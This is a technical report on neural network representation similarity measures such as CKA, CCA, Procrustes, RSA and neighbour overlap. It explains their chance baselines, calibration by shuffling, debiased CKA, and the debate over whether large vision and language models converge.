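# Do representation similarity scores detect shared features or shared statistics? Label randomization tests of the measures

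## What similarity measures compare, and why a high score is ambiguous

A representation similarity measure takes the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number, the score, for how similar that activity is. Some of these measures come from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with each other and with models. In machine learning, people use them to ask whether two networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar internals, or what changes when a network trains on different data. Many readers take a high score to mean that the two networks learned the same features, where a feature is a property of the input (such as an edge, a texture, or the mood of a sentence) that the network's activity tracks.

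That reading can be badly wrong. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took an image network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the first layers of the two networks on 20 CIFAR-10 images using a popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and got a score of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Then they took two more copies of the original network and added so much random noise to every weight that they treated the results as random networks. These two scored 0.99, although they seem unlikely to have had any learned features in common.

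### From activations to a matrix

A network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per input, its activation. The activations of a layer with $p$ neurons on $n$ inputs form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, which is the layer's *representation* of those inputs. Row $i$ holds the layer's response to input $i$, and column $j$ holds neuron $j$'s response to every input. In image networks, a neuron often produces a grid of numbers, one per position in the picture, and researchers either flatten the grid into extra columns or average over it. A layer with $q$ neurons in a second network, run on the same inputs, gives a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns.

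Comparing $X$ and $Y$ column by column does not work. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, does not change what the network computes, so column 17 of $X$ has no reason to correspond to column 17 of $Y$. The widths $p$ and $q$ may also differ. Looking for the best match for each neuron does not help much, because one-to-one matches are hard to find even between networks trained on identical tasks (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*). Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe the problem as the lack of a shared coordinate system.

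Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ belong to the same input, and nearly every measure relies on this correspondence.

### The measures

In the formulas below, $p \le q$ and each column of $X$ and $Y$ has had its mean subtracted. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$.

**Linear CKA** starts from the table $XX^\top$, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the dot product between the responses to inputs $i$ and $j$. It is a record of which inputs the layer treats alike. $YY^\top$ is the same record for the other network, with the same $n \times n$ shape whatever the widths. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought the measure to this use, write it as

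$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator is also the sum of squared dot products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other, so comparing inputs pair by pair amounts to comparing all pairs of neurons across the two networks.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons, $Xw_1$, and a weighted sum of the second's, $Yv_1$, that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, subject to being uncorrelated with the pair before, and carries on until it has $p$ correlations. The simplest score is their mean:

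$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

Morcos and colleagues objected that the plain mean counts every direction equally. They had watched networks train and seen many of the correlations keep changing long after performance had settled, which suggested that the directions behind them were noise. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity:

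$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle| ,$$

where $h_i$ is $Xw_i$ scaled to unit length and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

**Orthogonal Procrustes** rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports what distance remains:

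$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The minimization needs equal widths, but the right-hand form also works without them. Here a low number means similar. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale each matrix to Frobenius norm 1, which puts the distance between 0 and 2.

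Like CKA, **representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares two $n \times n$ tables. The tables usually hold distances, and the comparison is usually a rank correlation over the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs of inputs. The analyst chooses both the distance and the correlation, so RSA is a family of measures.

**Nearest-neighbour overlap** compares only which inputs lie closest to each other. For each input, it lists the $k$ nearest neighbours in $X$ and the $k$ nearest in $Y$. One common version divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one list, then averages this ratio over all inputs.

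*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys over fifty measures, though some compare outputs rather than representations. The crudest measures reduce each representation to one number, such as the length of its mean vector before centring, and compare the two numbers. These measures are the exception to the rule about rows, because they never pair the two networks' responses to the same input.

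### What each measure ignores

A measure has to ignore some differences between representations, such as the arbitrary order of the neurons, which would otherwise dominate the score. The table shows how changing one of the two representations affects each score. Its entries are for the unit-norm version of Procrustes, RSA with Euclidean distance and rank correlation, and neighbours found by cosine similarity without centring.

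| Change | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Rotate or reflect | none | none | changes if applied to $X$ | none | none | none |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Add the same vector to every row | none | none | none | none | none | changes |
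| Apply any invertible linear map | changes | none | changes if applied to $X$ | changes | changes | changes |

The entry for PWCCA and reordering differs from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, which lists PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the neurons. The survey's listing appears to be a mistake, because the weights $\alpha_i$ are sums over neurons and a sum does not depend on order.

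Most of the debate in the literature is about the last row. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others, as long as it flattens none completely. The case for ignoring such maps is that the next layer could undo one with its own weights, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give two replies. First, suppose a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, and $X$ and $Y$ are both invertible. Then $A=X^{-1}Y$ is an invertible map that turns $X$ into $Y$ exactly, so a measure that ignores such maps must treat *any* two such representations as the same. Second, stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance. Networks trained from different starting weights also tend to share those directions.

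CKA takes variance into account. A representation's principal components are the directions along which its activations vary most, second most and so on. The mean *squared* canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps between the components of $X$ and those of $Y$ with equal weights. Linear CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components before adding them up, so a high score can come almost entirely from a few high-variance components.

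Variance is a poor guide to what a network computes, though. Lampinen (2025) argues in *Representation biases* that networks can represent simple, linear features more strongly and more consistently than complicated ones, and that this biases analyses such as RSA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment with small networks. Two networks that both computed a hard function (whether a sum is odd or even) were less similar under RSA than either was to a network that computed only simple linear features.

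Measures that ignore rotation can also give a near-perfect score to two layers whose neurons divide up the work differently, because rotation mixes neurons together. A layer with one specialist neuron per category and a layer in which every neuron responds a little to everything can be rotations of each other. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a training penalty to some of them that encouraged neurons to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. CKA against ordinary networks averaged 0.976 for both the specialized networks and other ordinary ones, and RSA and a Procrustes score showed no significant difference either. Yet the specialized networks sent each digit through more separate pathways and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28%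 against 32%).

### Five sources of a high score

A similarity score of 0.9 between two layers could have at least five causes, and we can't tell from that score alone how much each contributed.

The *number of dimensions* can produce a high score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected CKA between unrelated representations grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs.

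The *inputs* can produce a high score because both networks receive the same ones. If two photographs are almost identical, nearly any network will respond to them almost identically, trained or not. Each network's table of pairwise similarities then partly reflects the similarities between the raw inputs, which is how Cui and colleagues explain their score of 0.99. The choice of inputs matters too. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to check how closely speech networks reproduce the acoustic layout of vowels, which phoneticians can measure without the networks. Pretrained networks scored 0.0545 higher than plain spectral features, but changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average.

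*Architecture* contributes to the score even before training. In the same study, networks with the trained models' architectures but random weights reached a median score of 0.50 against the vowel layout, compared with 0.90 for trained speech and audio models. Some of that 0.50 must come from the sound itself, since an untrained network still passes its input along, and the two contributions are hard to separate. Kornblith and colleagues found a clearer sign of architecture in residual networks, which repeatedly add a block's output to a running total. The similarity scores formed a grid because layers just after an addition resembled one another, while layers inside the blocks did not.

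A high score can also reflect *features learned whatever the labels*. Training on almost any photographs may produce edge detectors, whether the labels are dog breeds or random. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, had similar early layers, while their similarity to untrained networks was much lower. Inputs and architecture were the same in both comparisons, so training had made the two groups of networks more alike.

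The last possible explanation for a high score is *features learned from the labels*, which is what most people hope it shows. Kornblith and colleagues examined two CIFAR-10 networks and found that the subspace they shared near the output had roughly ten dimensions. This hints at features learned from the labels, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

### Shared features and shared statistics

This report uses *shared statistics* to mean similarity that comes from the number of dimensions, the inputs or the architecture, which two networks could show without having learned anything. *Shared features* means similarity in learned content, which is whatever in the representations depends on the training task, including features that training would produce under any labels.

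The distinction between shared features and shared statistics is disputable, because a feature is itself a statistic of the inputs. An edge detector is useful only because neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together in certain ways, so a network that acquires one has learned a statistical fact about photographs. Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Someone who accepts this hypothesis would hardly think the similarity between two networks less important because they share only statistics.

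The working definition avoids this problem by classifying similarity by its origin. Similarity counts as shared statistics if it comes from the inputs through a function that training did not change, and as a shared feature if training had to produce it. An edge detector that develops during training whatever the labels are is therefore a feature, though a person who cares about the task could reasonably group it with the input statistics. This choice affects how to interpret label randomization tests, which compare networks trained on different labels and so can reveal only features that depend on the labels. A measure that gives the early layers of such networks a high similarity score may be correct, because those layers may share features that don't depend on the labels.

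### Grounding: how to test a measure

Similarity measures can disagree about which layers are more alike. Ding and colleagues compared copies of the language model BERT pretrained with different random seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Choosing between the measures requires pairs of networks whose similarity is clear on other grounds, and finding such pairs is called grounding. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to do it.

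*Grounding by prediction* tests a similarity measure against behaviour. Ding and colleagues score each representation in a set on some ability, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on it. They take the most accurate representation as the reference, then check whether representations further from it in accuracy are also further from it according to the similarity measure. The reference has to be good because weak models can be weak in different ways, so two of them may be further from each other than from the best one.

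Two networks that give different outputs must have different representations somewhere, unless the final classifying layer accounts for the whole difference, but networks that give the same outputs may also have different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works this out for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In these networks, many settings of the weights compute the same function. For some types of solution, the table of similarities between inputs can vary, so RSA scores drift unpredictably as the weights move among equivalent settings. For types that fix the table uniquely, the scores hold steady. But two such types can fix different tables, so networks that compute the same function can get less than perfect RSA scores.

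In *grounding by design*, the experimenter trains groups of networks that should be similar within a group and different between groups, then checks whether the measure recovers the groups. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights and tested, for each layer, whether the measure rated the layer at the same depth in another copy as the most similar. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%.

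Such a test is only as reliable as the assumption behind its groups. The architecture fixes each layer's depth, so a measure could in principle pass the layer test by responding to architecture while detecting nothing that training added. *ReSi* reports checking on held-out data that its networks behaved as intended, but acknowledges that nobody can fully control what a network learns.

### Scrambled labels and shuffled inputs

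The label randomization test is a case of grounding by design in which the groups of networks differ only in their training labels. In the *ReSi* version, the labels are randomized to a different degree for each group, from not at all to completely. A network trained on true labels can find regularities that carry over to new inputs (a generalizing network), while one trained on random labels has no such regularities to find and can only fit each label individually (a memorizing network). The measure passes to the extent that it scores pairs from the same group as more alike than pairs from different groups. Since all the networks share the same inputs, architecture and number of dimensions, a difference in scores between the groups must come from the labels' effect on training.

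A second procedure sounds similar to scrambling the training labels but tests something different. Gröger and colleagues take two trained networks and randomly permute the rows of one representation, so that the response to a cat in $X$ might be paired with the response to a lorry in $Y$. The training labels aren't used, and neither network changes. The permutation removes the correspondence between inputs, and with it any similarity that came from the two networks responding to the same thing. The remaining scores form an input-shuffling baseline, which estimates what chance alone produces with matrices of that size and shape. A real score well above the baseline rules out chance, but the raw inputs, the architecture and both kinds of learned feature remain possible explanations. Scrambling the training labels instead keeps the correspondence between inputs and changes what the networks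 had to learn.

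## How dimension, sample size and layer search raise scores

Two layers whose activations are independent random noise get a CKA score of about 0.34, rather than zero, when each has 512 neurons and the score is computed on 1,000 inputs. The score depends on the number of neurons and inputs, and can be worked out from them with a short calculation.

### The chance score of CKA

Suppose the two layers have $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons (the $p$ and $q$ of the earlier formulas), and every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA's numerator adds up squared dot products between each neuron of one layer and each neuron of the other. Take one such pair, with activations $x$ and $y$ over the $n$ inputs, and subtract the mean from $y$. (Subtracting it from $x$ as well would not change the dot product.) For a given $y$, the dot product $x\cdot y$ has mean 0 and variance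 $\|y\|^2$, which is $n-1$ on average. The sample covariance of the two neurons is $x\cdot y/(n-1)$, so its expected square is $(n-1)/(n-1)^2 = 1/(n-1)$. Adding up over all pairs of neurons gives a result that Gröger and colleagues prove, with $X$ and $Y$ centred as before:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Each covariance is close to zero, but squares cannot cancel one another, and there are $d_xd_y$ of them.

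To get a score, we also need CKA's denominator. Let both layers have $d$ neurons and let the noise be Gaussian. In the covariance matrix of one layer, each of the $d$ diagonal entries has an expected square of $1+2/(n-1)$, and each of the $d(d-1)$ other entries has an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. These add up to $d(n+d)/(n-1)$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

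Dividing one expectation by another gives a close approximation at these sizes. With $d=512$, the chance score is 0.34 for 1,000 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. The score is roughly $d/n$ when there are many more inputs than neurons. It reaches 0.89 when there are eight times as many neurons as inputs, the upper end of the range in Gröger and colleagues' comparisons of vision and language models.

If a layer has far more neurons than inputs, random responses to different inputs are almost perpendicular and equally long. Each network's table of similarities between inputs is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so two such tables match regardless of what the networks compute.

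For the same reason, width also inflates the scores of representations that share a signal. Gröger and colleagues consider two noisy copies of a shared signal whose true CKA, the value for unlimited inputs, is $\rho^2$. They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, so two wide layers with a true CKA of 0.25 can score close to 1.

Real activations are not white noise, though. A few directions often carry much of the variance, which lowers the chance score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all ways of shuffling the rows of one representation:

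$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1},\qquad r_X=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,XX^\top)^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F^2}.$$

The participation ratio $r_X$ measures effective dimension. It equals 10 if a layer spreads its variance evenly over ten directions, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The formula holds because averaging $YY^\top$ over all shuffles removes any differences between inputs. Apart from centring, that average is a multiple of the identity matrix, so its overlap with $XX^\top$ depends only on the two traces. For white noise, the formula reduces to $d/(n+d)$.

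Effective dimension can grow much more slowly than width. Between the 70-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of language models, width grows eightfold, from 512 to 4,096, while the largest participation ratio of any layer rises only from 91.5 to 166.6. Estimating a trained network's chance score from its number of neurons can therefore greatly overstate it. Width still predicts the chance score to some extent. Among image networks of the same family, compared on the same 1,024 images, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a pair's total width and the score the pair had to beat to rule out chance.

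### Other measures, other baselines

Canonical correlation measures become unreliable as the number of neurons $d$ approaches the number of inputs $n$. With $n-1$ or more neurons, weighted sums of their activations can generally reproduce any centred pattern over the inputs, so every correlation that can be nonzero equals 1. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with noise, PWCCA rose to its maximum and stayed there. Mean CCA peaked near $d=n$ and then fell, because it divides the sum of at most $n-1$ nonzero correlations by $d$, which keeps growing. Procrustes-based similarity rose with $d$, much as CKA did. RSA stayed near zero because it correlates the distances between different inputs, and unrelated distances do not correlate on average.

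Nearest-neighbour overlap has a low chance score that does not depend on width. In the version that most of this literature uses, mutual k-nearest neighbours, the score is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among its $k$ nearest in the other, averaged over inputs. If the representations are unrelated, each neighbour in the first has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among the $k$ nearest in the second, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$. For $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$ that is 0.01, against 0.34 for CKA in the example with 512 neurons. The analyst can also use the same $k$ for every model, whereas the architecture determines the width.

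Sample size affects neighbour overlap differently. In a larger set of inputs, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so two networks have to agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ten. Shi and colleagues compared vision models with language models on captioned photographs. As the set grew from 256 photographs to 16,384, the median overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the chance score fell from 0.039 to 0.0006. The overlap therefore rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. When $k$ grew in proportion to $n$, the overlap stayed nearly stable for $k$ of 10 and 100. Neighbour scores from sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless $k/n$ is the same.

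### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers comparing two models often do not know which layers should correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. If a search covers $M$ pairs, and chance scores have mean $\mu$ and fluctuate around it by an amount $\sigma$ (more exactly, have Gaussian-like upper tails of that scale), Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

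$$\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}.$$

This bound holds even if the layers are not independent. A deeper model has more layer pairs to compare, so its highest score can be higher without the model being any more similar. In their simulation, each layer was independent noise with eight times as many dimensions as inputs, and the highest CKA rose as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128.

The size of this effect in real models depends on $\sigma$, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows slowly. Going from two 24-layer models to two 48-layer models increases the number of layer pairs from 576 to 2,304 but raises the second term of the bound by only a tenth. Shi and colleagues tested 136 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 inputs and found that the number of layer pairs contributed almost nothing. The average maximum over shuffled layer pairs was only 0.00006 higher than the largest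 average for any single layer pair.

Differences in effective dimension between layers of the same model did matter, because they lead to different chance scores. The layer pair with the largest chance score sets the level that an unrelated model could reach. In the same 136 comparisons, the 95% threshold for the maximum was on average 0.040 higher than the threshold for the layer pair that produced the reported score. Layer search therefore raises the threshold for real models, but mostly because of one or two high-dimensional layers.

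### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues use their input-shuffling baseline to correct any similarity measure, without needing a formula for the measure's chance score. For one pair of representations, the correction works as follows.

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ at random and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times; they recommend at least 200.
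3. Put the $K$ shuffled scores and the real one in a single list, sort it from low to high, and take the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale what lies above the threshold:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, 1 in the case of CKA.

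Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. For layers with 512 neurons and white activations, the threshold with 1,000 inputs is a little over 0.34, so a raw CKA of 0.50 becomes about 0.24. With 10,000 inputs the threshold is about 0.05, and the same raw score becomes about 0.47.

If the analyst searched over layers, the shuffled scores have to go through the same search. The analyst applies each random shuffle to all layers of the second model at once, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. For each shuffle, the analyst scores every layer pair and keeps the maximum, then builds the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work as well, because such scores still rose with depth in the simulation with independent layers.

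For unrelated representations, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time when $\alpha=0.05$. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from a handful of videos, for example, are not interchangeable, so the analyst has to restrict the shuffles to respect the grouping.

### Debiased CKA

CKA's chance score can be removed without shuffling. CKA multiplies two tables of similarities entry by entry and adds up the products. The diagonal entries are each input's similarity to itself, which is always positive, so their products always raise the score. When the tables are unrelated, similarities between different inputs are as likely to disagree in sign as to agree, so their products average out. Apart from a small effect of centring, the chance score therefore comes entirely from the diagonal.

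Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Write $K$ and $L$ for the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of $n$ ones. An estimator that Song and colleagues derived in 2012 measures the agreement between the tables as

$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top KL\mathbf 1\right],$$

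and the score is $h(K,L)/\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}$. Its average over all shuffles is exactly zero, as Shi and colleagues show, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Because it is centred on zero, it can come out slightly negative.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) argue for debiased CKA in comparisons between networks and brains, where the data often have many more columns than rows. They scored correctly ordered data, shuffled brain data and random data. They suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to structure inherent in brain recordings, as well as to the stimulus responses that debiased CKA can detect. The choice of version can reverse a conclusion. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes a case in which adding random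 noise to a language model's representation, or shuffling it, raised its ordinary CKA with another representation but not its debiased CKA.

Debiased CKA can also be too low. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out that a brain recording samples neurons as well as inputs. With few neurons, the usual debiased estimator can give arbitrarily small scores to two perfectly aligned populations, and the error grows with the intrinsic dimension of the representation. They propose an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling.

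Gröger and colleagues tested both corrections on synthetic data. Calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version. Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width when the representations shared a signal, and Gröger and colleagues conclude that it does not correct inflation from width. But it may be meant to measure something different. It treats the measured neurons as a sample from a larger population, which is a reason to discount noise that is independent in each neuron. In artificial networks, the analyst can usually record every neuron in a layer, so the simpler correction seems more appropriate.

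### Do large models converge?

Similarity scores across models of different sizes are best known as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues compared vision models' representations of images with language models' representations of the captions. The nearest neighbours of an image matched those of its caption more often when the language model was more capable.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability rank and its score. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, from 0.65 to −0.01 for debiased CKA, and, on a smaller set of models, from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes. The correlation for neighbour overlap with $k=10$ barely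 changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which seems right, since the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues had relied on survived. They say the global trend "largely disappears", which fits debiased CKA better than linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains.

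They also argue that models do not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Their evidence is that a variant of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near 0. This is weak evidence for disagreement, because such a narrow definition of "close" makes both models' similarity tables close to the identity matrix, which leaves little to compare.

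Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but two other groups have challenged the Aristotelian reading. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total link length, and then it counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap still generally rose with model size. When they also required shared links to have similar lengths, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees. On their account, the important distinction is between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure.

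Most of the tree result repeats the neighbour result, so the tree is a less global measure than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparisons, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but without a clear trend in size.

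Shi and colleagues' own challenge is about the layer search. For four families of language models, they measured how consistently CKA with the vision models rose with language model size, using a rank correlation where 1 means that CKA rose at every step. The first two columns of numbers use the best layer pair found by search, and the last two use fixed layers.

| Family | Best pair, raw | Best pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
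|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56B–7.1B parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1, 7B–30B | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3B–13B | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, 70M–6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

With fixed layers, calibrated CKA rose with model size in every family. The BLOOMZ models show how the layer search can hide this trend. Their highest scores mostly came from late layers, but the threshold came from the first two layers in all but one size, because those layers had the highest effective dimension. From the smallest model to the largest, the best score and the threshold both rose by 0.048, so the calibrated trend vanished. The threshold for the layers that produced the best score hardly changed, and when Shi and colleagues subtracted that threshold instead, the trend returned, at 0.76.

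This explanation does not fit every family. In LLaMA-1, the late layers had both the highest scores and the highest chance scores, and the trend was still −0.91 after the same adjustment. Chance similarity in that family did grow faster than the best score. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The fixed-layer results also depend on a preprocessing step, adopted from Huh and colleagues, that clips extreme activations. Without clipping, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

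Gröger and colleagues' correction shows that raw CKA overstated the evidence for convergence, but it does not rule out global convergence, and Shi and colleagues leave that question open. Gröger and colleagues also saw the trend for debiased CKA vanish after calibration, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it fell only from 0.37 to 0.36 over 187 pairs of models. Shi and colleagues cannot explain the difference.

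### Shared inputs survive the correction

All 204 pairs of vision and language models in Gröger and colleagues' study scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The models in each pair therefore have something in common, but they did not necessarily learn it. Shuffling removes the effects of both shared inputs and shared learning, so either could raise a score above the significance threshold.

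A simulation by Gröger and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fed the same Gaussian inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width, but calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They concluded that passing the same inputs through unrelated networks inflates scores without producing genuine similarity.

That cannot hold for all inputs. Take two random linear layers with $d$ neurons each, and let $r$ be the participation ratio of the raw inputs. A calculation like the one for noise shows that, as the number of inputs grows without limit, their CKA approaches roughly

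$$\frac{d}{d+r+1}.$$

This score no longer depends on the number of inputs, so more data will not lower it, whereas the shuffled scores do fall to zero as inputs are added. Debiased CKA approaches the same value. A score near zero requires inputs with many more effective dimensions than the layers have neurons. Unstructured Gaussian inputs can meet that condition, but photographs are much less likely to, because their neighbouring pixels vary together. With $d=512$ and $r=50$, two untrained layers would score about 0.91, and calibration would remove almost none of it.

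## How shared inputs and architecture raise scores

Two networks that respond strongly to the same property of their inputs can get a CKA score close to 1 even if they differ in everything else. Four photographs are enough to show this. They show a cat indoors in bright light, a dog outdoors in bright light, a cat outdoors in the dark, and a dog indoors in the dark. Three vectors record these properties, with one entry per photograph:

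$$u=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad v=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad w=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Here $u$ is brightness, $v$ separates cats from dogs, and $w$ separates indoors from outdoors. The three vectors are perpendicular, and each has mean 0 and length 1. Suppose network A has learned to distinguish cats from dogs, and its two neurons have activations $3u$ and $v$. Network B has learned to distinguish indoors from outdoors, and its two neurons have activations $3u$ and $w$. Each network responds three times as strongly to brightness as to the property its task depends on.

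The only nonzero dot product between a neuron of A and a neuron of B is $3u\cdot 3u=9$, so CKA's numerator is $9^2=81$. Each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{9^2+1^2}=\sqrt{82}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99 .$$

CCA finds one pair of directions with correlation 1 (brightness) and one with correlation 0, so mean CCA is 0.5. If brightness were $a$ times as strong as the task feature, CKA would be $a^4/(a^4+1)$, so even $a=2$ gives 0.94. With 1,000 photographs split evenly among the four kinds, CKA would still be 0.99 and the average shuffled score about 0.001, so an input-shuffling baseline would not help.

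A network C with activations $3w$ and $v$ can tell cats from dogs just as A can, but its strong feature is different.

| Measure | A and B (share the strong feature) | A and C (share the weak feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | 0 |

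Every measure except mean CCA puts A much closer to B than to C, although A and C can do the same task. The RSA score also depends on how the analyst compares distances. An ordinary correlation of squared distances would raise the score for A and B from 0.50 to 0.98. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the networks that computed whether a sum is odd or even are a trained version of A and C.

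Mean CCA cannot distinguish networks that match only in their large principal components from networks that match only in their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues raise this objection to measures that are unaffected by stretching the representations.

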